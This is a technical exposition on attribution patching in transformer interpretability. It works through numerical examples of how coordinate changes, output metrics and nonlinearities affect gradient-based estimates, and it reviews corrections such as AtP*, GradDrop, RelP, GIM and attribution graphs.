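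*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which changes of this kind a transformer's residual stream allows. Models that normalise by root-mean-square size, such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, allow any reordering of the coordinates and an independent sign flip for each. Models that also subtract the average, such as GPT-2, allow any reordering, but the signs can only be flipped all together. A sign flip negates both a coordinate's activation and its gradient, so their product stays the same, and reordering only moves that product to a different position.

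The positions in the list are therefore arbitrary. In one of Sweeney's tests with steering vectors, relabelling the coordinates changed the vectors' effects by less than 0.0001, but none of the ten largest coordinates before relabelling were among the ten largest after it. A published list of important residual-stream coordinates is meaningful only together with the weights it came from. Rotations are more disruptive because they mix the terms, as taking the sum and difference did.

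### How much a nonlinear change moves the estimate

Under a nonlinear change the Jacobian at a no longer describes the whole step from a to a'. If φ is smooth enough, Taylor's theorem gives

φ(a') − φ(a) = Jδ + ½ φ''[δ, δ] + third-order terms,

where φ''[δ, δ] is a vector with one entry for each new coordinate bₖ, the sum of (∂²bₖ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ) δᵢδⱼ over all i and j. Multiplying by the new gradient gives

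new estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ ∇M · J⁻¹φ''[δ, δ] + third-order terms.

The first term is the old estimate and the second is the leading part of the shift. In the expansion by Zhang and Wang, the old estimate's own error begins with the Hessian term ½ δᵀHδ. Both quantities are quadratic in the patch difference, so halving a small patch divides each by about four. A researcher can't dismiss the effect of nonlinear coordinates as a finer correction than the error itself. (An estimate that includes the Hessian term removes the disagreement at this order, since it matches the exact effect up to third-order terms in any smooth coordinates.)

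For the squares, φ''[δ, δ] is (2, 8), and multiplying by J⁻¹ halves it to (1, 4). The shift is ½ · (1 + 4) = 2.5, which is the whole increase from 3 to 5.5 because the third derivative of a square is zero. For the logarithms, the leading term is −2.5 but the actual shift is −1.21, because the patch is too large for the expansion to be accurate.

The formula agrees better with the actual shifts for a patch one tenth as long, from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.2). The exact effect of this patch is 0.32, and the estimates are 0.300 in the original coordinates, 0.278 in logarithms and 0.325 in squares. The formula predicts a shift of −0.025 for logarithms, where the actual shift is −0.022, and +0.025 for squares, which matches the actual shift. The original estimate is off by 0.020, so the choice of coordinates matters about as much as the curvature of M.

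There is also a geometric way to see this. Zhang and colleagues write the metric as a function F(t) of an additive shift tδ, and obtain the estimate as the derivative of F at t = 0. Following the same recipe in new coordinates moves the activation along a straight line there, which can be a curve in the old coordinates:

- In x and y, the path is (1 + t, 1 + 2t), with starting velocity (1, 2).
- In logarithms, it is (2ᵗ, 3ᵗ), with starting velocity (0.69, 1.10).
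- In squares, it is (√(1 + 3t), √(1 + 8t)), with starting velocity (1.5, 4).

All three paths run from (1, 1) at t = 0 to (2, 3) at t = 1, but they start with different velocities. The estimate is the dot product of the gradient (1, 1) and the starting velocity, which gives 3, 1.79 and 5.5. Exact patching uses only the endpoints, while attribution patching also depends on the path between them, which is determined by the choice of coordinates.

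A researcher could convert the velocity too, by using Jδ as the patch difference instead of φ(a') − φ(a). The estimate would then be 3 in all four coordinate systems. But Jδ is generally not the difference between the two activations in the new coordinates, so this only repeats the original calculation in different notation. It makes sense when the intervention is defined in particular coordinates, as in steering, where the researcher adds a known vector. When the replacement comes from another run, the researcher has only the two endpoints.

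Attribution patching also loses additivity in nonlinear coordinates. Nanda points out that the estimate for a sum of activations is the sum of the estimates, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Suppose two heads contribute equally to the patch, each adding (0.5, 1) to the activation. In the original coordinates, each head scores 1.5 and the total is 3. In squared coordinates, patching either head alone moves the activation to (1.5, 2) and scores ½ · 1.25 + ½ · 3 = 2.125. The two scores add up to 4.25, but the joint patch scores 5.5.

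### Only affine changes preserve every estimate

The converse has a short proof. Fix a starting activation a, and suppose that φ preserves the estimate for every metric and every replacement a'. Then

∇M(a) · J⁻¹(φ(a') − φ(a)) = ∇M(a) · (a' − a).

Choose M to be the first coordinate of the activation. Its gradient is (1, 0, …, 0), so the equation implies that the vectors J⁻¹(φ(a') − φ(a)) and a' − a have the same first entry. Repeating this with the other coordinates shows that the two vectors are equal, and multiplying by J gives

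φ(a') = φ(a) + J(a' − a).

Since a is fixed, J is a constant matrix. The equation holds for every a', so φ is affine.

The proof requires only one starting point and as many linear metrics as the activation has coordinates. Using only linear metrics or always patching from the same run therefore doesn't make any more coordinate changes safe.

For a particular metric, some nonlinear changes also leave every estimate unchanged. If M = x, for example, the change (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has no effect on the estimates because it alters only y, and M doesn't depend on y. Relying on this requires knowing which directions don't affect the rest of the network, and researchers usually run patching experiments to find that out. Activation functions and normalisation are sources of nonlinear changes inside real transformers, but the converse doesn't rule out their effect being small in a particular case.

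### How far the estimate can move

For a site with a single coordinate, the new estimate is

M'(a) · (φ(a') − φ(a)) / φ'(a).

The fraction (φ(a') − φ(a))/φ'(a) has the same sign as a' − a whether φ is increasing or decreasing, because a decreasing φ reverses the signs of both the numerator and the denominator. A smooth change of coordinate for a single neuron therefore cannot turn a positive estimate into a negative one.

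However, its size can be anything. With b = exp(ka), the fraction is (exp(kδ) − 1)/k. As k runs over the nonzero real numbers, this takes every value with the same sign as δ except δ itself, which the original coordinate gives. In the example, patching y alone from 1 to 3 has an exact effect of 2. The estimate is 2 in the original coordinate, 1.10 in the logarithm and 4 in the square.

If each neuron is its own site, rescaling each one separately can therefore put the nonzero estimates in any order of size. This is the counterpart, for nonlinear coordinates, of Kim's theorem about gradients.

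When a site has several coordinates, rescaling each one separately still preserves the sign of each term but can change the terms' relative sizes. If the terms have different signs, their sum can therefore change sign. For M = xy patched from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), the exact effect is −0.25. The original coordinates give an estimate of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the logarithms give −0.29, and the squares give +0.25. The squares gave the closest estimate for the patch to (2, 3), but their estimate for this patch has the wrong sign, so one success is no reason to prefer a coordinate system.

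If the change can also mix coordinates, any value is reachable. For the patch from (1, 1) to (2, 3), use the coordinates

(x, y + c(x − 1)²).

This change is smooth, and subtracting c(x − 1)² undoes it. At (1, 1) its Jacobian is the identity, so the gradient is still (1, 1). The replacement becomes (2, 3 + c), the patch difference is (1, 2 + c), and the estimate is 3 + c. The estimate equals the exact effect when c = 2 and is −10 when c = −13.

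The same construction works for any site with at least two coordinates, provided that neither δ nor the gradient is zero. Choose a vector v that is neither parallel to δ nor at right angles to ∇M, and let ℓ be the part of δ at right angles to v. Then define

φ(a + h) = a + h + c(ℓ · h)² v.

Because ℓ · v = 0, adding a multiple of v doesn't change ℓ · h, so subtracting c(ℓ · h)²v recovers the original activation. The Jacobian at a is the identity. The new estimate is ∇M · δ + c(ℓ · δ)²(∇M · v). Both factors multiplying c are nonzero, so the right choice of c can make the estimate equal any number.

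If all smooth coordinates were equally acceptable, the size and sign of an estimate on a vector would therefore carry no information. In ordinary use, estimates can still be informative, because researchers choose their coordinates in advance and keep them for all prompts, whereas the construction adapts φ to one patch and one gradient. Still, the result shows that invariance arguments alone can't bound the disagreement. A bound needs a limit on how strongly φ bends between a and a'.

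Attribution patching can also be exact in some coordinates. For positive x and y, we can describe the activation by the coordinates (xy, y). The metric M is then the first coordinate, so its gradient is (1, 0) and the estimate is 6 − 1 = 5. But writing down these coordinates requires already knowing M, which for a real network is the whole computation downstream of the site.

However, if ∇M(a) = 0, then (J⁻¹)ᵀ∇M is also zero, so the estimate is zero in every smooth coordinate system. A researcher who ranks sites by attribution patching will therefore miss a site in a flat region of M, whichever coordinates they use. If the estimate is zero only because ∇M and δ are orthogonal, a nonlinear coordinate change can make it nonzero, as both nonlinear coordinate systems did for the patch to (1.5, 0.5).

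This holds only if the inverse of φ is differentiable at the starting point. For example, let M = a³ and patch a from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0, but the exact effect is 1. In the coordinate b = a³, the metric is b and the estimate is 1. The cube is invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, has an infinite slope at 0, so J⁻¹ doesn't exist there.

### Sparse autoencoder features

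A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from a list of thousands. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. An encoder computes the feature strengths f₁, …, fₘ from the activation, and a linear decoder adds the directions up again:

a = d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + ε.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, d₀ is a constant and ε is the error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reproduce. The encoder is nonlinear and usually produces more features than a has coordinates, so this is not an invertible coordinate change, but the estimates still add up correctly.

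Treat M as a function of the strengths and the error. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to fᵢ is ∇M · dᵢ, and its gradient with respect to ε is ∇M. Write Δfᵢ and Δε for the changes between the two runs. The constant d₀ cancels, so

Σᵢ (∇M · dᵢ) Δfᵢ + ∇M · Δε = ∇M · (Σᵢ Δfᵢdᵢ + Δε) = ∇M · δ.

The estimates for the features and the error sum to the estimate for the raw activation. The proof uses only the linearity of the decoder, since the encoder determines the size of each Δfᵢ but does not appear in the derivatives.

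For M = xy and the patch from (1, 1) to (2, 3), suppose an autoencoder has the features d₁ = (1, 1), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 0), with d₀ = 0. It encodes the first activation as strengths (1, 0, 0) with no error and the second as (2, 0.8, 0) with error (0, 0.2). The attributions are 2 · 1 = 2 for the first feature, 1 · 0.8 = 0.8 for the second, 0 for the third and 0.2 for the error, for a total of 3. Another autoencoder could divide this total differently, for example as 1 for d₃ and 2 for d₂. The total is therefore useful for checking the arithmetic but not for judging which dictionary of features is better.

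The equality fails if we drop the error and run the network on the reconstruction, because the sum then lacks ∇M · Δε and we compute the gradient at a different activation. It also fails if we record the strengths nonlinearly. With ln(1 + fᵢ) in place of fᵢ, the first feature's attribution is 1.62 and the second's is 0.59, so the total falls to 2.41.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested such estimates while keeping the error term. They used four pairs of a language model and an autoencoder, drawn from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When switching off a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. A linear regression of the output on the feature's strength did so in 17–35%.

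In an example chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed that probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both changes.

It makes sense to test the direction of change, because relabelling a single strength cannot reverse the sign of its estimate. But Guo and colleagues switched each feature off at every position after the first, so this guarantee applies to each position's term and not necessarily to the sum of those terms.

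Zhang and Wang warn that an encoder's nonlinearity adds another source of curvature, whose size they haven't measured. The warning applies when the gradient passes through an encoder, as when a researcher traces how one layer's features affect a later layer's features. If a patch overwrites feature strengths directly, the encoder adds nothing to the error because it comes before the patched site.

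### Rescaling the output metric

A researcher can reparameterize the output as well as the activation. Kramár and colleagues list next-token loss, a difference in log probabilities and the probability of the correct token as common metrics. Some of these are functions of one another; for example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability.

Suppose we replace M with g(M), where g is smooth and has a positive slope. The chain rule gives the new estimate as

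g'(M(a)) ∇M · δ.

On one prompt, every patch starts from the same unpatched run, so M(a) and therefore g'(M(a)) are the same for all sites. Applying g to the metric thus multiplies every estimate by the same nonzero factor, which preserves their ranking by magnitude. If g is decreasing, as when converting probability to loss, the factor is negative and all the signs reverse.

The exact effects don't share a common factor. Suppose only two answers are possible, so the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + exp(−M)), where M is the logit difference. If a patch lowers M from 4 to 0, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.5, a change of −0.482. But the slope of the probability at M = 4 is only 0.0177, so even if M is linear in the activation, the estimated change in probability is 0.0177 · (−4) = −0.071, about a seventh of the true change. If the patch instead raises M from 0 to 4, the starting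 slope is 0.25 and the estimate is +1, which would raise the probability from 0.5 to 1.5. Estimating M first and then converting it to a probability gives the right answer in both directions.

Averaging over prompts causes a further problem, because g'(M(a)) differs between prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) averages its scores over a set of prompt pairs. If the metric is a probability, prompts where the model is confident contribute very little to such an average.

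For example, suppose two prompts have starting logit differences of 4 and 0. Patching head A lowers only the first difference, by 4, and patching head B lowers only the second, by 1.

| Average effect over the two prompts | Head A | Head B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference, exact and estimated | −2 | −0.5 |
| Probability, exact | −0.241 | −0.116 |
| Probability, estimated | −0.035 | −0.125 |

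Head A has the larger exact effect by either metric, but head B has the larger average estimate when the metric is the probability. The estimates still rank the heads correctly within each prompt. The order reverses in the average because the first prompt has a weight of 0.0177 and the second has a weight of 0.25. Dividing each prompt's effects by its own gap between the clean and corrupted runs also reweights an average, but dividing all prompts' effects by the same number doesn't.

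The choice of metric affects exact patching too. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested GPT-2 XL on factual-recall prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They restored MLP outputs at each token, then divided the summed effects at the subject's last token by those at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probability as the metric and 1.22 with logit difference. With random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two metrics disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

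Zhang and Nanda also missed a component when they used probability as the metric on the task of picking the right name. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the correct answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for a negative effect meant below −0.027. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both heads with it. When they replaced all the names in the prompt, the correct name's probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

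They recommend the logit difference and advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same view from how a transformer works. The logit difference is roughly linear in the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to it. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The near-linearity of the logit difference is also a reason to use it for gradients, since a first-order estimate is more accurate when the metric is closer to linear.

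Zhang and Nanda also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from that of the clean run, reasonable for finding circuits. Attribution patching can use this metric only when it patches clean activations into the corrupted run. If it instead patches corrupted activations into the clean run, the divergence starts at zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero at every site. Attribution patching then assigns zero to every component, and neither a smooth change of activation coordinates nor a smooth rescaling of the divergence can change that.

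## Taking the gradient before or after an activation function, softmax or normalisation

Moving the patching site from one side of a nonlinear function to the other is a nonlinear change of coordinates. For a neuron, the two sides are the pre-activation, which is its value before the activation function, and the post-activation, which is its value after. For an attention head, they are the scores it computes for each position it can read from, and the positive weights summing to 1 that softmax produces from those scores. Exact patching gives the same effect on either side of such a function, but attribution patching usually doesn't.

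Let z be the value before the function f, and suppose that everything downstream depends on z only through h = f(z). The metric is then M(z) = N(h), where N is the computation after f. Patching z to z' changes the metric by N(f(z')) − N(f(z)), and patching h to f(z') changes it by the same amount. This holds even if f isn't invertible, because two values of z that give the same h have the same downstream effect.

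If J is the Jacobian of f at z, the chain rule gives these estimates:

before f: ∇N · J(z' − z)

after f: ∇N · (f(z') − f(z))

Both estimates use the gradient of N at f(z). The estimate taken before f approximates the change in h using the slope of f at z, while the estimate taken after f uses the actual change in h. The estimate taken after f is therefore exact whenever N is linear, however nonlinear f is.

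The assumption about z holds for neurons and attention scores, but not for most residual-stream vectors. Each attention or neuron layer reads a normalised copy of the vector, while the original continues to later layers. Patching one normalised copy is therefore equivalent to patching the stream only at the last normalisation before the logits, because the stream reaches the logits only through it.

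### Neurons

In the simplest case, the metric equals the post-activation, so N is linear. The table shows patches from −1 to 2 and from 2 to −1, for ReLU and for GELU.

| Activation function | Patch to the pre-activation | Exact effect | Estimate before | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | −1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU | 2 to −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| GELU | −1 to 2 | 2.11 | −0.25 | 2.11 |
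| GELU | 2 to −1 | −2.11 | −3.26 | −2.11 |

ReLU is flat at −1, so the estimate taken before it is zero and a researcher would miss the neuron. Patching in the other direction gives an estimate that is too large, because it applies the starting slope of 1 even below zero, where ReLU is flat.

With GELU, the estimate for the patch from −1 to 2 even has the wrong sign, because GELU's slope at −1 is slightly negative. GELU falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 before it rises, so it isn't invertible. A smooth, invertible change of a single coordinate can't reverse the estimate's sign.

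Kramár and colleagues use post-activations for their neuron sites because the metric is closer to linear in them.

### Attention scores and attention weights

Suppose a head can read from two positions, and let d be the first position's score minus the second's. The softmax gives the first position the weight 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Let the metric M equal this weight, as it would if reading from the first position contributed 1 to M and reading from the second contributed 0.

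Suppose a patch moves d from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the exact effect is −0.878. The slope of the weight at d = 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change in d, −8, gives an estimate of −0.020, about 1/44 of the true effect. Taking the gradient with respect to the weights gives exactly −0.878, because a head's output is a weighted average, so it is linear in the weights.

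The error depends on where the patch starts. Moving d from −2 to 6 has an exact effect of 0.878, and the estimate on the scores is 0.840. At d = −2 the softmax isn't in the flat region where one position has nearly all the weight.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the slope for any number of positions. If sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the rate at which the metric changes with that weight, the slope with respect to the score at position j is

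sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If one position has nearly all the weight, every term in this expression contains a small weight and the slope almost vanishes. The slope also almost vanishes if several positions share the weight and supply similar information, because the differences gⱼ − gₖ are then small. Lowering one score in this case moves weight to another position with much the same content, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair.

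When attention is saturated, a large patch can have a large exact effect that the gradient misses. Under self-repair, however, changing a single score has little effect, so attribution patching is correct to give a small estimate. The effect is large only if the patch lowers several scores together.

### Normalisation

Dividing a vector n by its length |n| is the core of the normalisation in a transformer. Let u = n/|n|, and let the metric be w · u for some fixed vector w. Its gradient is

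(w − (w · u)u)/|n|.

The subtraction removes the part of w along n, so the estimated effect of a patch that only changes the vector's length is correctly zero.

If the patch also turns the vector, the estimate is off by a factor equal to the ratio of the new length to the old. Let θ be the angle between n and n', and suppose the metric is the component of the normalised vector perpendicular to n, in the plane of n and n'. The exact effect is sin θ, but the estimate is (|n'|/|n|) sin θ, so it is twice the exact effect if the patch doubles the length.

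Kramár and colleagues discuss Nanda's recommendation to treat the length in the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. The next table compares the normalised vectors that this frozen version and the ordinary gradient predict when the starting vector is (1, 0).

| New vector | Exact result | Ordinary gradient | Frozen length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0): longer | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
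| (0.6, 0.8): turned | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (1.2, 1.6): turned and longer | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |

The ordinary gradient is exact if only the length changes, and the frozen version is exact if only the direction changes. When both change, neither is reliable. In the last row, the ordinary prediction is off by 0.89 and the frozen one by 1.

Kramár and colleagues find that freezing helps whenever the two vectors have the same length. Except in some unusual cases, it also helps when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. If the vectors are close together, freezing mostly increases the error. A single neuron or head changes the residual stream only slightly, so the ordinary gradient works better for it. Replacing a whole residual-stream vector can change its direction a lot without changing its length much. They expect freezing to help in that case, but did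 not test this on a language model.

### AtP* and the query and key correction

Kramár and colleagues propose AtP*, which adds two corrections to attribution patching. Both are meant to reduce false negatives, which are sites with a large exact effect but a small estimate.

One correction moves the gradient to the other side of the softmax. A head's scores come from queries and keys, so a gradient with respect to a query or key has to pass through the softmax and can vanish there. For queries, the correction has four steps:

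1. Run the prompt that supplies the replacement activations, and save its queries.
2. Run the prompt to be patched, save its keys and attention weights, and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.
3. Combine each replacement query with the saved keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that an exact patch of the query would produce.
4. Subtract the original weights and multiply the difference by the gradient from step 2.

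The weights in step 3 generally differ from those in the run that supplied the query, because that run also has different keys. Using that run's recorded weights would estimate the effect of replacing both the queries and the keys.

Keys require more work because patching one changes a score at every later position. Recomputing all the weights for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that, when one score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another. If the patch raises the score by Δ, the log-odds of the corresponding weight s, ln(s/(1 − s)), also rise by Δ. This gives the new weight, and the other weights share the remainder. The time then grows with the square of the prompt length, and the whole correction for queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

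In the two-position example, the correction changes the estimate from −0.020 to the exact value, −0.878. In a real model, it removes only the error from the softmax, and any curvature after the attention weights can still cause error.

### Cancellation and GradDrop

The other correction, GradDrop, addresses errors that changing the coordinates at the site wouldn't fix. A site can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing what later layers do. If these effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the site look unimportant.

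For example, suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total.

GradDrop runs the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 20 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1, dropping the site's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 18 gives 0.01. The score is 1.18/19 ≈ 0.062, about six times the original estimate. The score is useful for deciding which sites to patch exactly, but it doesn't estimate the signed effect of the patch because it adds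 absolute values.

Kramár and colleagues tested the corrections on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the gains by counting the forward passes needed to find and check the sites with the largest exact effects, and they present the results as curves instead of a single figure. On a prompt about Barcelona and Spain in the 12-billion-parameter model, the query and key correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention sites. GradDrop moved the most underestimated neurons much higher in the ranking. For two of the three neurons they highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which indicates strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was underestimated.

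Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often affects one prompt and not another. They recommend both corrections for a single pair of prompts. For averages, they recommend only the query and key correction on attention sites and plain attribution patching on post-activation neurons. They compared how the methods rank sites, but did not measure how closely the estimates match the sizes of the exact effects.

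### RelP changes the slopes

A researcher can also leave the site where it is and change the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, borrow rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its components layer by layer. Relevance patching, or RelP, still multiplies the patch difference by a list of slopes, but it computes the slopes with these changes:

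- In normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant.
- GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats this factor as a constant.
- In attention, it treats the attention weights as constants.
- Where a layer multiplies two activations that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient.

For linear layers, the simplest rule keeps the ordinary gradient. The forward pass is unchanged, and the compute required is the same as for attribution patching.

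The GELU rule replaces the slope at x with Φ(x) = GELU(x)/x, the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve at x. It is therefore exact for a patch that sets the pre-activation to zero. For the earlier patch from −1 to 2, the exact effect is 2.11, and the rule gives 0.48 where the ordinary gradient gives −0.25. For the patch from 2 to −1, the exact effect is −2.11, and the rule gives −2.93 where the ordinary gradient gives −3.26. The rule improves both estimates, but taking the gradient at the post-activation gives the exact effect without it.

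In any smooth coordinate system, a gradient estimate of the change in M equals ∇M · δ to first order in δ, because nonlinear coordinates add only terms of second order or higher. RelP scores can differ from ∇M · δ at first order, so they are not gradient estimates of M in any such system. For example, at a pre-activation of −1, the slope of GELU is −0.083 but RelP uses 0.159, so the signs disagree even for a tiny patch. The query and key correction in AtP* does match ∇M · δ to first order, because f(z') − f(z) approaches J(z' − z) as z' approaches z.

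*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes RelP as a gradient through a replacement model that has the same forward pass and a modified backward pass. On one prompt, treating some quantities as constants defines an ordinary function, and RelP takes its gradient. But the constants differ between prompts, so there may be no single function with the RelP slopes at every activation. For example, if the metric is the second coordinate of n/|n|, treating |n| as a constant gives the slopes (0, 1/|n|). A function whose slope in the first coordinate is 0 everywhere can't depend on that coordinate, so its slope in the second coordinate can't either, but 1/|n| does.

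The rules also depend on how a calculation is coded. RelP halves the gradient of the product xy. If the code instead computes xy as exp(ln x + ln y), the halving rule doesn't apply, so the score doubles. The ordinary gradient is the same in both cases.

RelP can still approximate large patches better than attribution patching, and it did so at several kinds of site. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts that test whether a model picks the right name, using eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For the outputs of neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but its gains on attention outputs were smaller.

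A correlation doesn't change if every estimate is too large or too small by the same factor, so it is better evidence for using RelP to compare sites than for using it to predict effect sizes. The experiment also did not include queries and keys as sites. When attention weights are held constant, a query or key scores zero because it affects the output only through those weights. The patch that moved the score difference from 6 to −2 would therefore get 0, an even worse estimate than −0.020.

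In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to select sparse autoencoder features involved in subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These features preserved about as much of the model's performance as those chosen by integrated gradients with 10 points, and RelP needed only a single backward pass.

### GIM estimates joint changes

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, also freezes the divisor in normalisation and halves gradients at products. Unlike RelP, it sends gradients through the attention weights. It recomputes these weights for the backward pass with a softmax at temperature 2, which halves the scores before the softmax and so spreads the weights more evenly.

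The recomputed softmax is meant to counteract self-repair. Edin and colleagues compare self-repair to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. The prisoner survives only if both soldiers are stopped, so stopping one does not reveal his role. GIM therefore tries to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores at once.

This target differs from exact patching of one score. Suppose three positions have scores 5, 5 and 0, where reading from the first two contributes 1 to the metric and reading from the third contributes 0. The table gives the effect of lowering the first score, or the first two, to 0. The GIM row uses the flattened weights in Edin and colleagues' slope formula.

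| | First score only | First two scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact patching | −0.003 | −0.330 |
| Ordinary gradient on the scores | −0.008 | −0.017 |
| Flattened weights, as in GIM | −0.095 | −0.189 |

The flattened weights improve the estimate for the joint patch but make the estimate for the single patch about 29 times too large. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question. A change early in the network may affect several scores or only one, but GIM assumes it always affects all the scores that interact.

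The halving rule rests on a similar assumption about the size of the patch. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query 4X and a key 5X, whose product is 20X². If X falls from 3 to 0, the product falls by 180. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, so halving it gives the right answer. But if X falls only from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the gradient predicts 120 and the halved gradient predicts 60. In this example, halving improves the estimate only if the new X is below 1.5, half the starting value. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification because a component may contribute much more to the query than to the key.

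They tested GIM on a public benchmark that scores how well the selected connections preserve a model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13 across the benchmark's models and tasks, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for the ordinary gradient (higher is better). On a second score, which ignores the signs of the estimates, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients.

Exact patching of single connections was available for three of the combinations. On the name task, it scored slightly higher than GIM in GPT-2 (2.30 against 2.24) but lower in Qwen 2.5 (1.21 against 2.02). On multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5, it scored 0.85 and GIM scored 2.47. A method that reproduced the exact effects perfectly would score the same as exact patching, so GIM's lead in Qwen 2.5 can't come from estimating those effects more accurately. That lead is evidence that accounting for joint effects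 helps to select a set of connections that works together.

The recomputed softmax also contributes less than the other two changes. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and tested how well the method identified important input words. For Gemma 2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59, where higher is better. It scored 0.53 without the recomputed softmax, 0.37 without frozen normalisation, and 0.09 without halving.

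### Linear effects in attribution graphs

Researchers can also make freezing part of the definition of what they measure. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build attribution graphs, which show how a language model's features influence one another on one prompt. They train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network related to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's neuron layers. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's neurons and those of all later layers.

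For a given prompt, they replace the neuron layers with these features and add fixed error terms, so that the activations and outputs match the original model exactly. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. What remains between one feature and the next consists of additions and multiplications by constants. A feature's pre-activation is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier nodes in the graph, including features, input words and error terms:

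hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ.

Here aₛ is the activation of source s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its direct connection to target t. Each connection starts after one activation function and ends before the next, so it doesn't pass through any. Changing aₛ by any amount δ therefore changes the target's pre-activation through direct connections by exactly wₛₜδ, and the first-order estimate of this change has no error.

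Indirect effects aren't linear, because they pass through the activation functions of intermediate features. Each function outputs zero below a threshold, so a small change upstream can switch its feature on or off.

The effects are also exact only for the replacement model. Without error terms or freezing, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next word on half of the test prompts. The error terms make the outputs match on the prompt under study, but Ameisen and colleagues stress that the two models may still respond differently to changes.

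Freezing attention leaves out every effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. For example, when the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through attention weights, which the graph doesn't account for. Freezing the divisors also leaves out the rescaling that occurs when a feature changes the length of the residual-stream vector.

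They test the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. The results are mostly consistent, but these tests also keep the attention weights fixed, so they can't detect effects that the graphs miss because of frozen attention. A follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains attention weights by interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

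### Comparing the estimates on both sides

Computing the estimate on both sides of a nonlinear function gives a cheap check for curvature. For a neuron it requires no passes beyond those of attribution patching, which already supply the values and gradients on both sides. For a query or key it requires the recomputed softmax from AtP*. Subtracting the formulas gives

after − before = ∇N · [f(z') − f(z) − J(z' − z)].

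The expression in brackets is the error of a linear approximation to f over the patch. If the estimates differ, f must be nonlinear between z and z', and at least one of the estimates is wrong.

The size of the gap can also be informative, because the error of the estimate before f is the gap plus the error of the estimate after f:

exact − before = (after − before) + (exact − after).

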